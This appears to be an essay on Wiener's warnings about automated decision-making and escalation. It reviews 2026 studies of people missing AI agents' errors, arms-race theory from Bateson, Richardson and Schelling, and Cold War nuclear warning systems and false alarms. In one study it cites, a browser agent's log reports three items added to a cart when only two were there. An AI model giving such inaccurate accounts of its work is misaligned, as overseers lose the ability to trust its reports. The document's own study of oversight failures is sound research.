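Recent experiments suggest that people often miss a machine's mistakes even when nobody is rushing them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it contained an error that the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it or question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

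They caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. They had the means and the time to intervene, but no sign that anything was wrong. This supports Wiener's point about information better than his point about speed.

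A visible failure made people more careful, but possibly not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people. There was better evidence that learning about their mistakes helped. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they caught rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, though practice may account for some of the increase.

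A better display may not be enough to solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. He believed it, but the cart contained only two. In Wiener's terms, the telltale showed the order and not the position of the switch. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study of only 12 people could easily fail to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

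Time pressure seems to make mistakes worse, even when it doesn't make them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's suggestions. They had to hurry on half of the images. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7 per cent of the time it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Hurrying did not make this happen more often, but the resulting errors were larger. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites driving experiments in which people doing something else at the wheel reacted more slowly when lane-keeping failed without warning, and strayed from their lane more often.

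*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested a task closer to Wiener's subject. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were more likely to change them if they had heard that the adviser was well tested.

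Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people trust machines to the right degree. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task themselves have good reason to take advice and are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

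Requiring a person to make the final decision does not always prevent a mistaken attack, because the person may reject correct information from the machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

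None of these experiments put anyone in charge of a real weapon. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on supervising AI is either rather artificial checking tasks or general argument. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a trained crew would miss a mistake, but they are better evidence against assuming that people will catch one just because they are present.

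Military supervisors may also have far more to check than these participants did. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the Iran war, the system reportedly delivered information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A person can still decide on every strike, but each person has many more decisions to make.

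In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how AI agents produce steps faster than anyone can properly review them, and how supervisors tend to stop paying close attention when they have to approve one request after another. The supervisors' own skills also tend to fade. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready he is when it fails. An officer watching for a nuclear attack is an extreme case, because he can expect to spend his whole career learning only from exercises and false alarms.

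## How did cyberneticians explain arms races and runaway conflict?

Wiener wrote mainly about one country and its machine. In his war-game argument, the enemy is only an opponent to outscore, and the machine is dangerous because its side has defined victory badly. But the enemy may also have a machine, or may arm itself because it sees the first country arming. Other people supplied the theory of how two sides drive each other to escalate. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson did the most important work before cybernetics had a name, and both wrote about people.

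### Schismogenesis

Bateson (1904–1980) studied the Iatmul of the Sepik River in New Guinea. He noticed that some groups there provoked each other into ever more extreme behaviour. In a 1935 article, later reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), he named this process schismogenesis, meaning the creation of a split.

In symmetrical schismogenesis, both sides do the same thing. If one clan boasts and the other boasts back, each may push the other to boast more, until they become enemies. In complementary schismogenesis, the two sides do different things that fit together. One group is assertive and the other gives way, which encourages the first to be more assertive. Bateson thought this also ended in hostility and breakdown if nothing restrained it.

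He saw both kinds in Europe. Symmetrical rivalry between nations was far advanced, leaving them "ready to fly at each other's throats", while social classes within each nation were growing apart in the complementary way. Dictators' associates were pushing the dictators into ever greater pride. The article did not discuss armaments, and its only definite examples of symmetrical behaviour were boasting and commercial rivalry.

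Bateson was more interested in what holds these processes back. A small amount of the opposite kind of relationship might help a good deal, as when a squire plays in the village cricket match once a year. A shared enemy can unite two rivals, though they may then start a new spiral with that enemy. Trade seemed a weak defence, because the nations of Europe were cutting their trade as their rivalry grew. Leaders might also recognize the process and cooperate to stop it, but Bateson doubted they would listen to anthropologists. He expected governments to go on reacting "to each other's reactions rather than pay attention to circumstances".

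Bateson's article on schismogenesis made little impression, according to Thomassen's *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes* (2016). Bateson developed the idea in *Naven* (1936), his book on the Iatmul. Richardson had a way to tell which rivalries would run away and which would settle down, which Bateson's idea still lacked.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker who drove ambulances in France during the First World War. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* describes how he worked on a trial weather forecast between tours at the front, using methods that forecasters later adopted. He published his first mathematical account of the causes of war in 1919 and a fuller one in 1939. He was a forerunner of cybernetics but never a member of Wiener's circle. He issued *Arms and Insecurity* himself on microfilm in the 1940s, but most readers first met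 his arms-race theory when it was published as a book in 1960.

Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries. Richardson assumed that each country arms faster when the other has more arms, and more slowly when its own arms are already expensive:

- rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, and *a* and *b* measure restraint, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are grievances that each country would have even if the other were unarmed. They are negative for a country that is content.

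To see when the race settles, suppose the first country permanently adds one unit of arms. The second country arms until the cost of its extra weapons balances its extra fear. That happens when *b* times the addition equals *l*, so it adds *l*/*b* units. By the same reasoning, the first country responds by adding *k*/*a* for each of those. Its original unit has come back as

(*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) = *kl*/*ab*

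The race is stable when *kl*, the two reactions multiplied together, is less than *ab*, the two restraints multiplied together. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the countries approach a balance. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, each round is larger than the last.

The full mathematics gives the same answer. If the two countries' distances from the balance point grow at a common rate *r*, the equations require

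(*r* + *a*)(*r* + *b*) = *kl*

When *kl* is less than *ab*, both solutions for *r* are negative and any disturbance dies away. When *kl* is greater than *ab*, one solution is positive and arms grow without limit.

In the simplest case, two identical countries have equal arms, *x*, and each arms at the rate (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*, where *k* is its reaction to the other's arms, *a* its restraint and *g* its grievance. If *k* is 0.5 a year, *a* is 1 and *g* is 1, the rate is 1 − 0.5*x*, so both countries stop arming at 2 units each despite their permanent grievance. If *k* is 1.2 instead, arms grow at a rate of 0.2 times their current level per year even without any grievance, and double in about 3.5 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.2).

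Grievance does not appear in the stability condition. If the second pair has a grievance of −1, so that both countries are content, each arms at the rate 0.2*x* − 1. Below 5 units they disarm, but above 5 they race, so a chance event that takes them from 4 to 6 can start an arms race between two countries with no quarrel. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people condemn as aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness". In Richardson's model, if both countries scrap all their weapons but keep their grievances, they start arming again at once.

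### When both sides react faster

Suppose machines make everything in the second pair happen ten times faster, so that reaction rises from 1.2 to 12 and restraint from 1 to 10. Reaction still exceeds restraint, so the pair is still unstable, but arms now grow at a rate of 2 a year and double in about four months. A stable pair also settles faster. With a reaction of 5 and a restraint of 10, half of any disturbance disappears in about seven weeks instead of nearly 17 months.

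| Reaction | Restraint | What happens to a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Halves every 1.4 years |
| 5 | 10 | Halves every 0.14 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | Doubles every 3.5 years |
| 12 | 10 | Doubles every 0.35 years |
| 5 | 1 | Doubles every 0.17 years |

So speed alone does not make a stable rivalry unstable in this model, but speeding up reactions while restraint stays at its old pace can. The last row makes this change to the stable pair with a reaction of 0.5, and the rivalry runs away, doubling every two months. This is a two-sided version of Wiener's time-scale mismatch. It is also a plausible description of automation, because a computer can speed up detection and response, while the things that restrain a government, such as budgets, debates and diplomacy, still depend on people.

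"Automated escalation" is a later reading of Richardson's equations, not an argument he made. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his remark that foreign politics before 1914 had "a rather machine-like quality", but he meant that governments had behaved predictably. Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) notes that in *Arms and Insecurity* he called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The later reading is tempting partly because a computer that follows a preset rule fits that phrase very well.

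In Richardson's model, *x* is a stock of arms that a country builds up over years, and the model includes no decision to use force. Applying the model to two automatic systems exchanging fire changes what *x* means and requires a source of restraint other than the cost of weapons, which hardly matters in a battle that lasts ten minutes.

### Do real arms races follow the equations?

Richardson tested his model on the military budgets of the four main continental powers before the First World War. The figures are in millions of pounds.

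| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | – |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

If two similar alliances follow the equations, the yearly rise in their total arms spending should increase linearly with the total. Richardson plotted the four rises and found that they lay very close to a line with a slope of 0.73, which implies that reaction exceeded restraint by 0.73 a year. The line reached zero at a balance point of about £194 million, and at that slope any excess over it would double in about 11 months. Richardson counted trade between the alliances as goodwill and concluded that this goodwill would just have offset £194 million of arms spending. In 1909 the alliances spent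 £199 million, and he thought this small excess had started the race that led to the war.

Four points can't support such a striking result. Adding the two alliances together also hides who was reacting to whom. France and Russia raised their spending by £12.5 million between 1909 and 1911, while Germany's fell slightly, from £63.1 million to £62.5 million. Germany's spending then rose by £27 million in 1913 alone. Perhaps Germany was reacting late, but it also had other reasons to worry, including the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913.

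Smith explains that military spending can grow exponentially because each side is reacting to the other, because of arms manufacturers and military bureaucracies at home, or because both countries fear a third. The German political scientist Dieter Senghaas thought the histories of individual weapons mostly supported domestic explanations. The equations are also vague enough to pass most tests, since a researcher can try different measures of arms and different time lags until something fits.

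Smith surveyed the statistics with the economist Paul Dunne and found little evidence that pairs of countries follow stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like the best example. Their spending seemed to follow such a pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. The model is more useful for asking what drives a rivalry than for forecasting one.

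Whether arms races lead to war is a separate question. By Richardson's own count, historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl examined 86 disputes between states. Three of the 13 that followed an arms race ended in war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12 per cent), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes, and found with all of them that arming made escalation to war significantly more likely.

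Sample's result is the best reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not establish that arming causes war, because countries also arm when they expect to fight. The 1930s are also an awkward case for Richardson's theory. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* blames the Second World War on the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Richardson himself considered whether an arms race could end peacefully in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951). The American and Soviet race later did, after four decades without a war between the two countries.

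### From vicious circles to positive feedback

Between 1946 and 1953, Bateson attended the Macy conferences in New York, where Wiener, von Neumann and others discussed feedback with psychologists and social scientists. He began to use the engineers' vocabulary, and in a 1949 essay he redescribed schismogenesis as a "regenerative" circle, or positive feedback. He added that the same circuit may amplify a change or correct it, depending on its load and timing.

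In the same essay, Bateson borrowed Richardson's mathematics for symmetrical schismogenesis, but he chose the wrong equation, one in which each side arms in proportion to how far it is behind. Suppose one country has 10 units and the other 6, and each closes a quarter of the gap every year. They move to 9 and 7, then 8.5 and 7.5, and end up level at 8. If the stronger country refuses to disarm, the weaker one catches up and both stop. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this equation is always stable when it includes restraint. Richardson had rejected it as a complete account because arms races do happen. For an arms race to run away, each side must want to be well ahead, as Britain did before 1914 when it aimed for a fleet as large as the next two combined.

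Bateson's formula for complementary schismogenesis reverses the sign, and it does produce runaway growth in the gap between the countries. If they start at 10 and 6, they move to 11 and 5, then to 12.5 and 3.5. So his formulas fit dominance and submission better than the rivalry for which he is usually cited.

The essay was mainly about Bali, where Bateson had found almost no schismogenesis among adults. Two men who had quarrelled could register the quarrel with the local ruler's representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine. This froze the quarrel without resolving it. Villagers similarly explained that an enemy who came to fight would find the old ditch around their settlement and go home. Bateson thought these customs showed that upbringing and institutions can stop a spiral, even if people have a natural tendency to start one. He did not claim that the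 Balinese were always peaceful, since one of their kingdoms had conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok.

Bateson kept the comparison with weapons for the rest of his life. The reference article *Gregory Bateson* quotes a 1978 passage in which he points out that billiard balls "do not respond to each other's responses", and that armaments races depend on people doing so. He came closest to Wiener in a 1966 lecture, "From Versailles to Cybernetics", where he worried about governments using computers and game theory to choose their moves in the Cold War. He argued that any government that took the computer's advice would be endorsing the rules it had fed in, when the real problem was how to change them. Like Wiener's complaint about badly scored war games, this was a warning about computers that advise leaders, not about two machines that provoke each other.

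Magoroh Maruyama, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made positive feedback a separate subject of study in *The Second Cybernetics* (1963). He complained that cyberneticians had concentrated on processes that correct deviations and neglected those that amplify them. In one of his examples, a farmer settles at a random spot on a uniform plain. Others join him, somebody opens a tool shop, and eventually a city grows there. A historian who looked for something special about the soil at that spot would find nothing, because the city grew from a chance choice that later arrivals amplified.

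He also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart, which is to count the links in which an increase in one thing causes a decrease in the next. If the number is even, the loop amplifies changes, and if it is odd, the loop counteracts them. In an arms race, one country's arms increase the other's fear, which increases its arms, which increase the first country's fear. There are no decreasing links, and zero is even, so the loop amplifies. But more arms also leave less money, which means fewer arms. That loop has one decreasing link, so it counteracts the race. Maruyama noted that the outcome for the whole system depends on the strength of each loop, which Richardson's condition measures exactly for two countries.

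Applying Maruyama's argument to arms goes beyond his paper. He named "international conflicts" once, in a list with mental illness and the growth of capital, and did not mention armaments or automatic weapons. The machine he was interested in would invent things by amplifying a promising idea. Even so, his example of a city is a useful warning to anyone investigating how a war began. A small accident may have started the process, and the result may be larger than either that accident or the two sides' original intentions can explain.

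### Deutsch and Rapoport on the strategists

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, treated government as a problem of steering in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He borrowed several of his terms from the gunner's problem that Wiener had worked on. A government must cope with a changing situation (its load), and it responds after a delay (lag) and with a certain strength (gain). It does better if it can aim at where events will be (lead). A stronger response helps up to a point, after which the government overshoots, like the operator who corrects an old error too hard.

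Deutsch also criticized deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. He observed that its supporters wanted to frighten their opponents very badly and then rely on them to stay cool and rational. In feedback terms, the threat adds to the other government's load just when it most needs to steer well. A reader can apply lag and gain to an automatic missile system, but Deutsch's book was about how people in government take in information and learn from it.

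Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, had used Richardson's work in an earlier book to describe fights in which neither side thinks ahead. In *Strategy and conscience*, which has an introduction by Deutsch, Rapoport (1964) considered people who think ahead a great deal. Burns (1965), in *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?*, describes the book's critique of theories of rational decision, its exposure of the pitfalls of strategic thinking, and its plea for "ideological disarmament" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

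One of Rapoport's favourite examples was the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both disarm and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gets one more point by arming, whatever the other does, so two careful players both arm and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Richardson had described what people do if they don't stop to think, but these players arm even after thinking. Rapoport concluded that strategists could not simply add conscience to their calculations at the end, because the trouble began when they saw the other side only as an opponent.

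Rapoport's targets in 1964 were human strategists, not automatic weapons, but he later wrote one of the simplest programs for conflict. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Rapoport won with "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Two copies of it cooperate indefinitely, but if one attacks by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake happens to stop them. This automated conflict happens without hostility on either side, but the retaliation never gets stronger because each program only copies the other's last move.

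### The strategists' reply

Many strategists in the early 1960s had a good answer to the claim that more arms mean more danger. They thought the right weapons could make war less likely. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) described a new approach to arms control that treated deterrence as the basis of security and tried to improve it. He wanted potential enemies to collaborate on military measures that would make war less likely or less violent.

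Smith makes the distinction on which this argument depends. An arms race is stable if the quantity of arms settles down, and a strategic balance is stable if neither side gains by attacking. Two countries can have one without the other. Imagine that each has 100 missiles in known places, and that a warhead has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything leaves the enemy with about 50 missiles and itself with none. It would be mad to attack. Now give each missile ten warheads. A country can fire 30 missiles, aim three warheads at every target, and leave the enemy with

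100 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5

missiles while keeping 70 of its own. The number of missiles has not changed, but whoever shoots first now has a large advantage. If both countries then put their missiles on submarines that nobody can find, the advantage disappears again, even if they build twice as many. The Balinese ditch was a cheaper solution of the same sort.

This reply refutes any simple version of Richardson's theory in which danger rises with the quantity of arms, but it doesn't show that deterrence is safe. In a 1959 article on the website of Air & Space Forces Magazine, Albert Wohlstetter of RAND called the nuclear balance precarious and deterrence "neither assured nor impossible". Deterrence would take constant effort to maintain, and each side's effort might look to the other like preparation for an attack.

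In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling had also described a spiral that can happen within minutes. A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Their fears reinforce each other although neither has acquired another weapon. Schelling extended the example to warning systems that make mistakes. A radar operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and start a war.

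Of these accounts, the one by the strategist Schelling comes closest to describing automated escalation, because it combines mutual alarm, unreliable instruments and very little time. His remedy was to build forces that could survive a first strike, so that a commander who saw something on the radar could wait to find out what it was. If forces might not survive, commanders have a reason to shorten the time between warning and launch, and the easiest way to do that is to remove some of the people from the process.

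## How close did nuclear forces come to the automation Wiener described?

Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that he knew "nothing to contradict the assumption" that Russia, the United States or both were toying with learning machines that would choose the moment to push the atomic-bomb button. This is very weak evidence, because both governments kept their nuclear plans secret and Wiener had stayed away from military work since the 1940s. He would have known nothing to contradict the assumption even if it was false.

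The records published since then show no sign that the United States or the Soviet Union gave a learning machine the job Wiener described. They can't rule out that someone considered it, since the idea may have gone no further than a memo or a conversation, and Russia has released far less than the United States. But by 1964 computers were already doing much of the work that leads up to a launch.

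### SAGE and the missile without a pilot

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was a computer network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. Much of the design came from MIT, where Wiener was still teaching. The first centre opened in New Jersey in 1958.

Radar stations sent their readings by telephone line to a direction centre. A computer there combined the readings into tracks, compared these with the flight plans of known aircraft and displayed them on screens. Officers decided whether an unexplained aircraft was hostile and chose a weapon to send against it. The computer then calculated where a fighter could intercept the aircraft, and could send steering instructions straight to the fighter's autopilot.

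SAGE faced a much easier form of the problem that Wiener's wartime predictor had failed to solve. Nobody can steer a shell after firing it, but SAGE kept tracking the bomber and correcting the fighter's course. If the bomber turned and made the first forecast wrong, there was time to make another.

SAGE also directed the Bomarc missile, which grew out of GAPA, a Boeing project that may have been the one Wiener refused to help in 1946. The SAGE computer guided the missile by radio until the missile's own radar found the target. Many Bomarcs had nuclear warheads, so in the early 1960s a computer could guide a nuclear weapon most of the way to its target, although a person still had to pick the target and order the launch. A mistake could have killed everyone on an airliner, but it would have happened over North America and would not have looked like an attack on the Soviet Union.

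SAGE could not stop ballistic missiles, which soon became the greater danger.

### Early warning and war plans

The United States could only hope to detect incoming missiles in time to respond. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the amount of warning each new system could provide.

| System | In use from | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| BMEWS, large radars in the far north | Early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
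| 474N, coastal radars for submarine missiles | Late 1960s | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Satellites that detect the heat of a launch | Early 1970s | 25 to 30 minutes |

The satellites gave the most warning time because they could detect a missile as it left its silo, while radar could detect it only after it rose above the horizon. The satellites could not give much warning of missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast, because those missiles had only a short way to fly.

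Detection was automatic. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, sent the number of missiles detected to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers then compared the sensors and discussed the result by telephone with increasingly senior people. The order to fire would come from the president, or in some emergencies from commanders to whom he had delegated the power. Bombers could take off before anyone was sure of an attack because their crews would turn back unless they received a further order, but missiles could not be recalled after launch.

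Computers also helped prepare the attack that the president would order. From 1960, military planners used them to draw up a single national war plan, which matched thousands of weapons to targets and timed the explosions so that American forces would not destroy one another. Each version took many months, so in a crisis a president could only choose an attack from the existing plan.

Edwards (1996) argues in *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of a history of Cold War computing, that the speed and scale of nuclear war "erased the space of human decision-making". A person still had to start the war, so "erased" is too strong, but a president with a few minutes and a short list of prepared attacks would have had little to decide.

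The plan had some of the faults that Wiener expected in war games. The planners calculated damage from blast but not from fire, which was harder to predict but might well be greater. The first version also called for attacking China along with the Soviet Union, even if China had taken no part in the war. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, had months in which to object to this. He did, and the next version allowed a president to leave China out.

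The American system that came closest to automatic attack was a conventional one, Operation Igloo White. From 1967 to 1972, the Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect trucks and people by noise, heat and the smell of urine. Computers in Thailand guided jets to the right square on the map and could release the bombs while the pilot watched. Edwards writes that the whole process normally took no more than five minutes.

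The guerrillas learned to set off the sensors with bags of urine and recordings of trucks. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, but a 1971 Senate report found that the previous year's claims exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. This closely resembled the victory on points that Wiener had described, even though the computers did not learn.

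### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American surprise attack would kill them, or cut them off from their forces, before they could order a reply. Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s, would allow the Soviet Union to retaliate anyway.

The general staff would activate Perimeter in a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the ground shocks, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions, and its equipment would check whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the system detected explosions and the link had failed, the power to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

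Perimeter therefore had two automatic stages, with a decision by a few people between them. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* reports that the Soviets had considered and rejected a version with no people in it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was still uneasy about so much automation with so few people. The officers in the bunker would have had hardly any way of checking the sensor readings, since the decision would fall to them only when they could not reach senior commanders.

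Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely, because a leader who knows his forces will retaliate even if he is dead does not have to fire on a doubtful warning. This is close to Schelling's argument for weapons that can survive a first strike. The common joke that a secret doomsday machine deters nobody does not apply to his argument, because the leaders Yarynich wanted to calm were in Moscow and knew about it. But his argument depends on those leaders trusting Perimeter enough to wait, and nobody outside Russia knows whether they did.

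The United States gave the job of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system to people, keeping a general in the air day and night from 1961 to 1990 with the equipment to launch missiles if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. The National Security Archive could say only that Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, but in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it was still in service.

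### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a large missile attack. The radar had been operating for only a few days. By the usual account, NORAD's display showed a 99.9 per cent certainty of an attack. A real attack would have left people about 15 minutes to respond.

The radar had detected the moon. A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo took

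2 × 384,000 ÷ 300,000 = 2.56 seconds

to come back, compared with about three hundredths of a second for a missile 4,500 kilometres away. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and its equipment matched the old echo to a recent pulse, which made the moon look like something much nearer.

Officers doubted the report because the radar was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The engineers then changed the equipment to reject echoes from the moon. Wiener's point about fail-safe devices fits this alarm well, since nobody had foreseen that the moon could trigger it.

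### The exercise on the screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and commanders decided against retaliation.

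The apparent attack came from a training scenario. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD's computers were running test software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual story, that a technician put the wrong tape into a computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

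Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, describes this alarm in his memoirs. At three in the morning, William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems showed no missiles.

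Gates probably gave the wrong date for the call. UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but other accounts put it at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was late morning in Washington. The call may have come the following June, when an alarm came in the middle of the night.

The November 1979 alarm resembles Wiener's war-game argument more closely than any other event in the nuclear record. He had worried about a machine that knew nuclear war only from games, and in the alarm a game was mistaken for a real attack for several minutes. The officers who saw it had trained on similar scenarios, so it probably looked just as they expected a war to look. But the computer had learned nothing from the game and was not programmed to win it. The alarm confirms only the part of Wiener's argument that says a simulation can enter into a real decision.

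Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought it gratuitously insulting. He was also disturbed by officials' complacency about false alerts, which he said were not rare.

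### A 46-cent chip, 1980

NORAD's computers continuously sent the other command posts routine messages with the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. Early on 3 June 1980, some of the zeros turned into twos, so 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on the way. Missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive in a few minutes.

Bomber crews started their engines and the airborne command post taxied into position. Another command plane took off in the Pacific. Commanders called off the alert because the radars and satellites themselves showed nothing unusual. The false alarm recurred three days later, while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that some crews started their engines again but officers stopped the alarm at a lower level.

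The Pentagon blamed a faulty chip worth 46 cents, along with bad message design. The design seems the more serious fault, because chips sometimes fail and a wrong digit was enough to turn a routine message into a report of nuclear war. The system did not check the number against the radars before sending it.

Odom got another such call at four one morning, about a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

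### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and rated the information highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the data. The missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, but ground radars could not confirm them until they were much closer, and his superiors wanted an answer within minutes.

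Petrov told them it was a false alarm. He didn't think the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which were new. He later said that he had been far from certain and put the odds at about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had passed on the alarm as genuine, his superiors would still have had to convince the country's leaders, and radar would eventually have shown that no missiles were coming. But tensions were already high. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB and by now the country's leader, had told the agency that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.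 The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

The review also describes a KGB computer model that may be the closest thing on record to the machine Wiener had in mind. It combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, and took a low score as a sign that the Americans might be tempted to attack. By 1984 the score was 45. The model controlled no weapons, and there is no evidence that it adjusted its own weights. But a leader who believed the score would have been more likely to believe a satellite warning of an attack.

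### Did human judgement work?

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter after the June alarms that another malfunction might one day cause another false alert. But he argued that "human safeguards", meaning people who read and check the data, left no chance of an irreversible action. On this view, Wiener underestimated the officers and his fear was exaggerated.

Brown's view has considerable merit. A Senate report found that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers conferred about 147 possible threats, or roughly two a week, besides the handful that put forces on alert. They dismissed nearly all of the 147 easily. People who see that many false alarms get used to doubting their screens.

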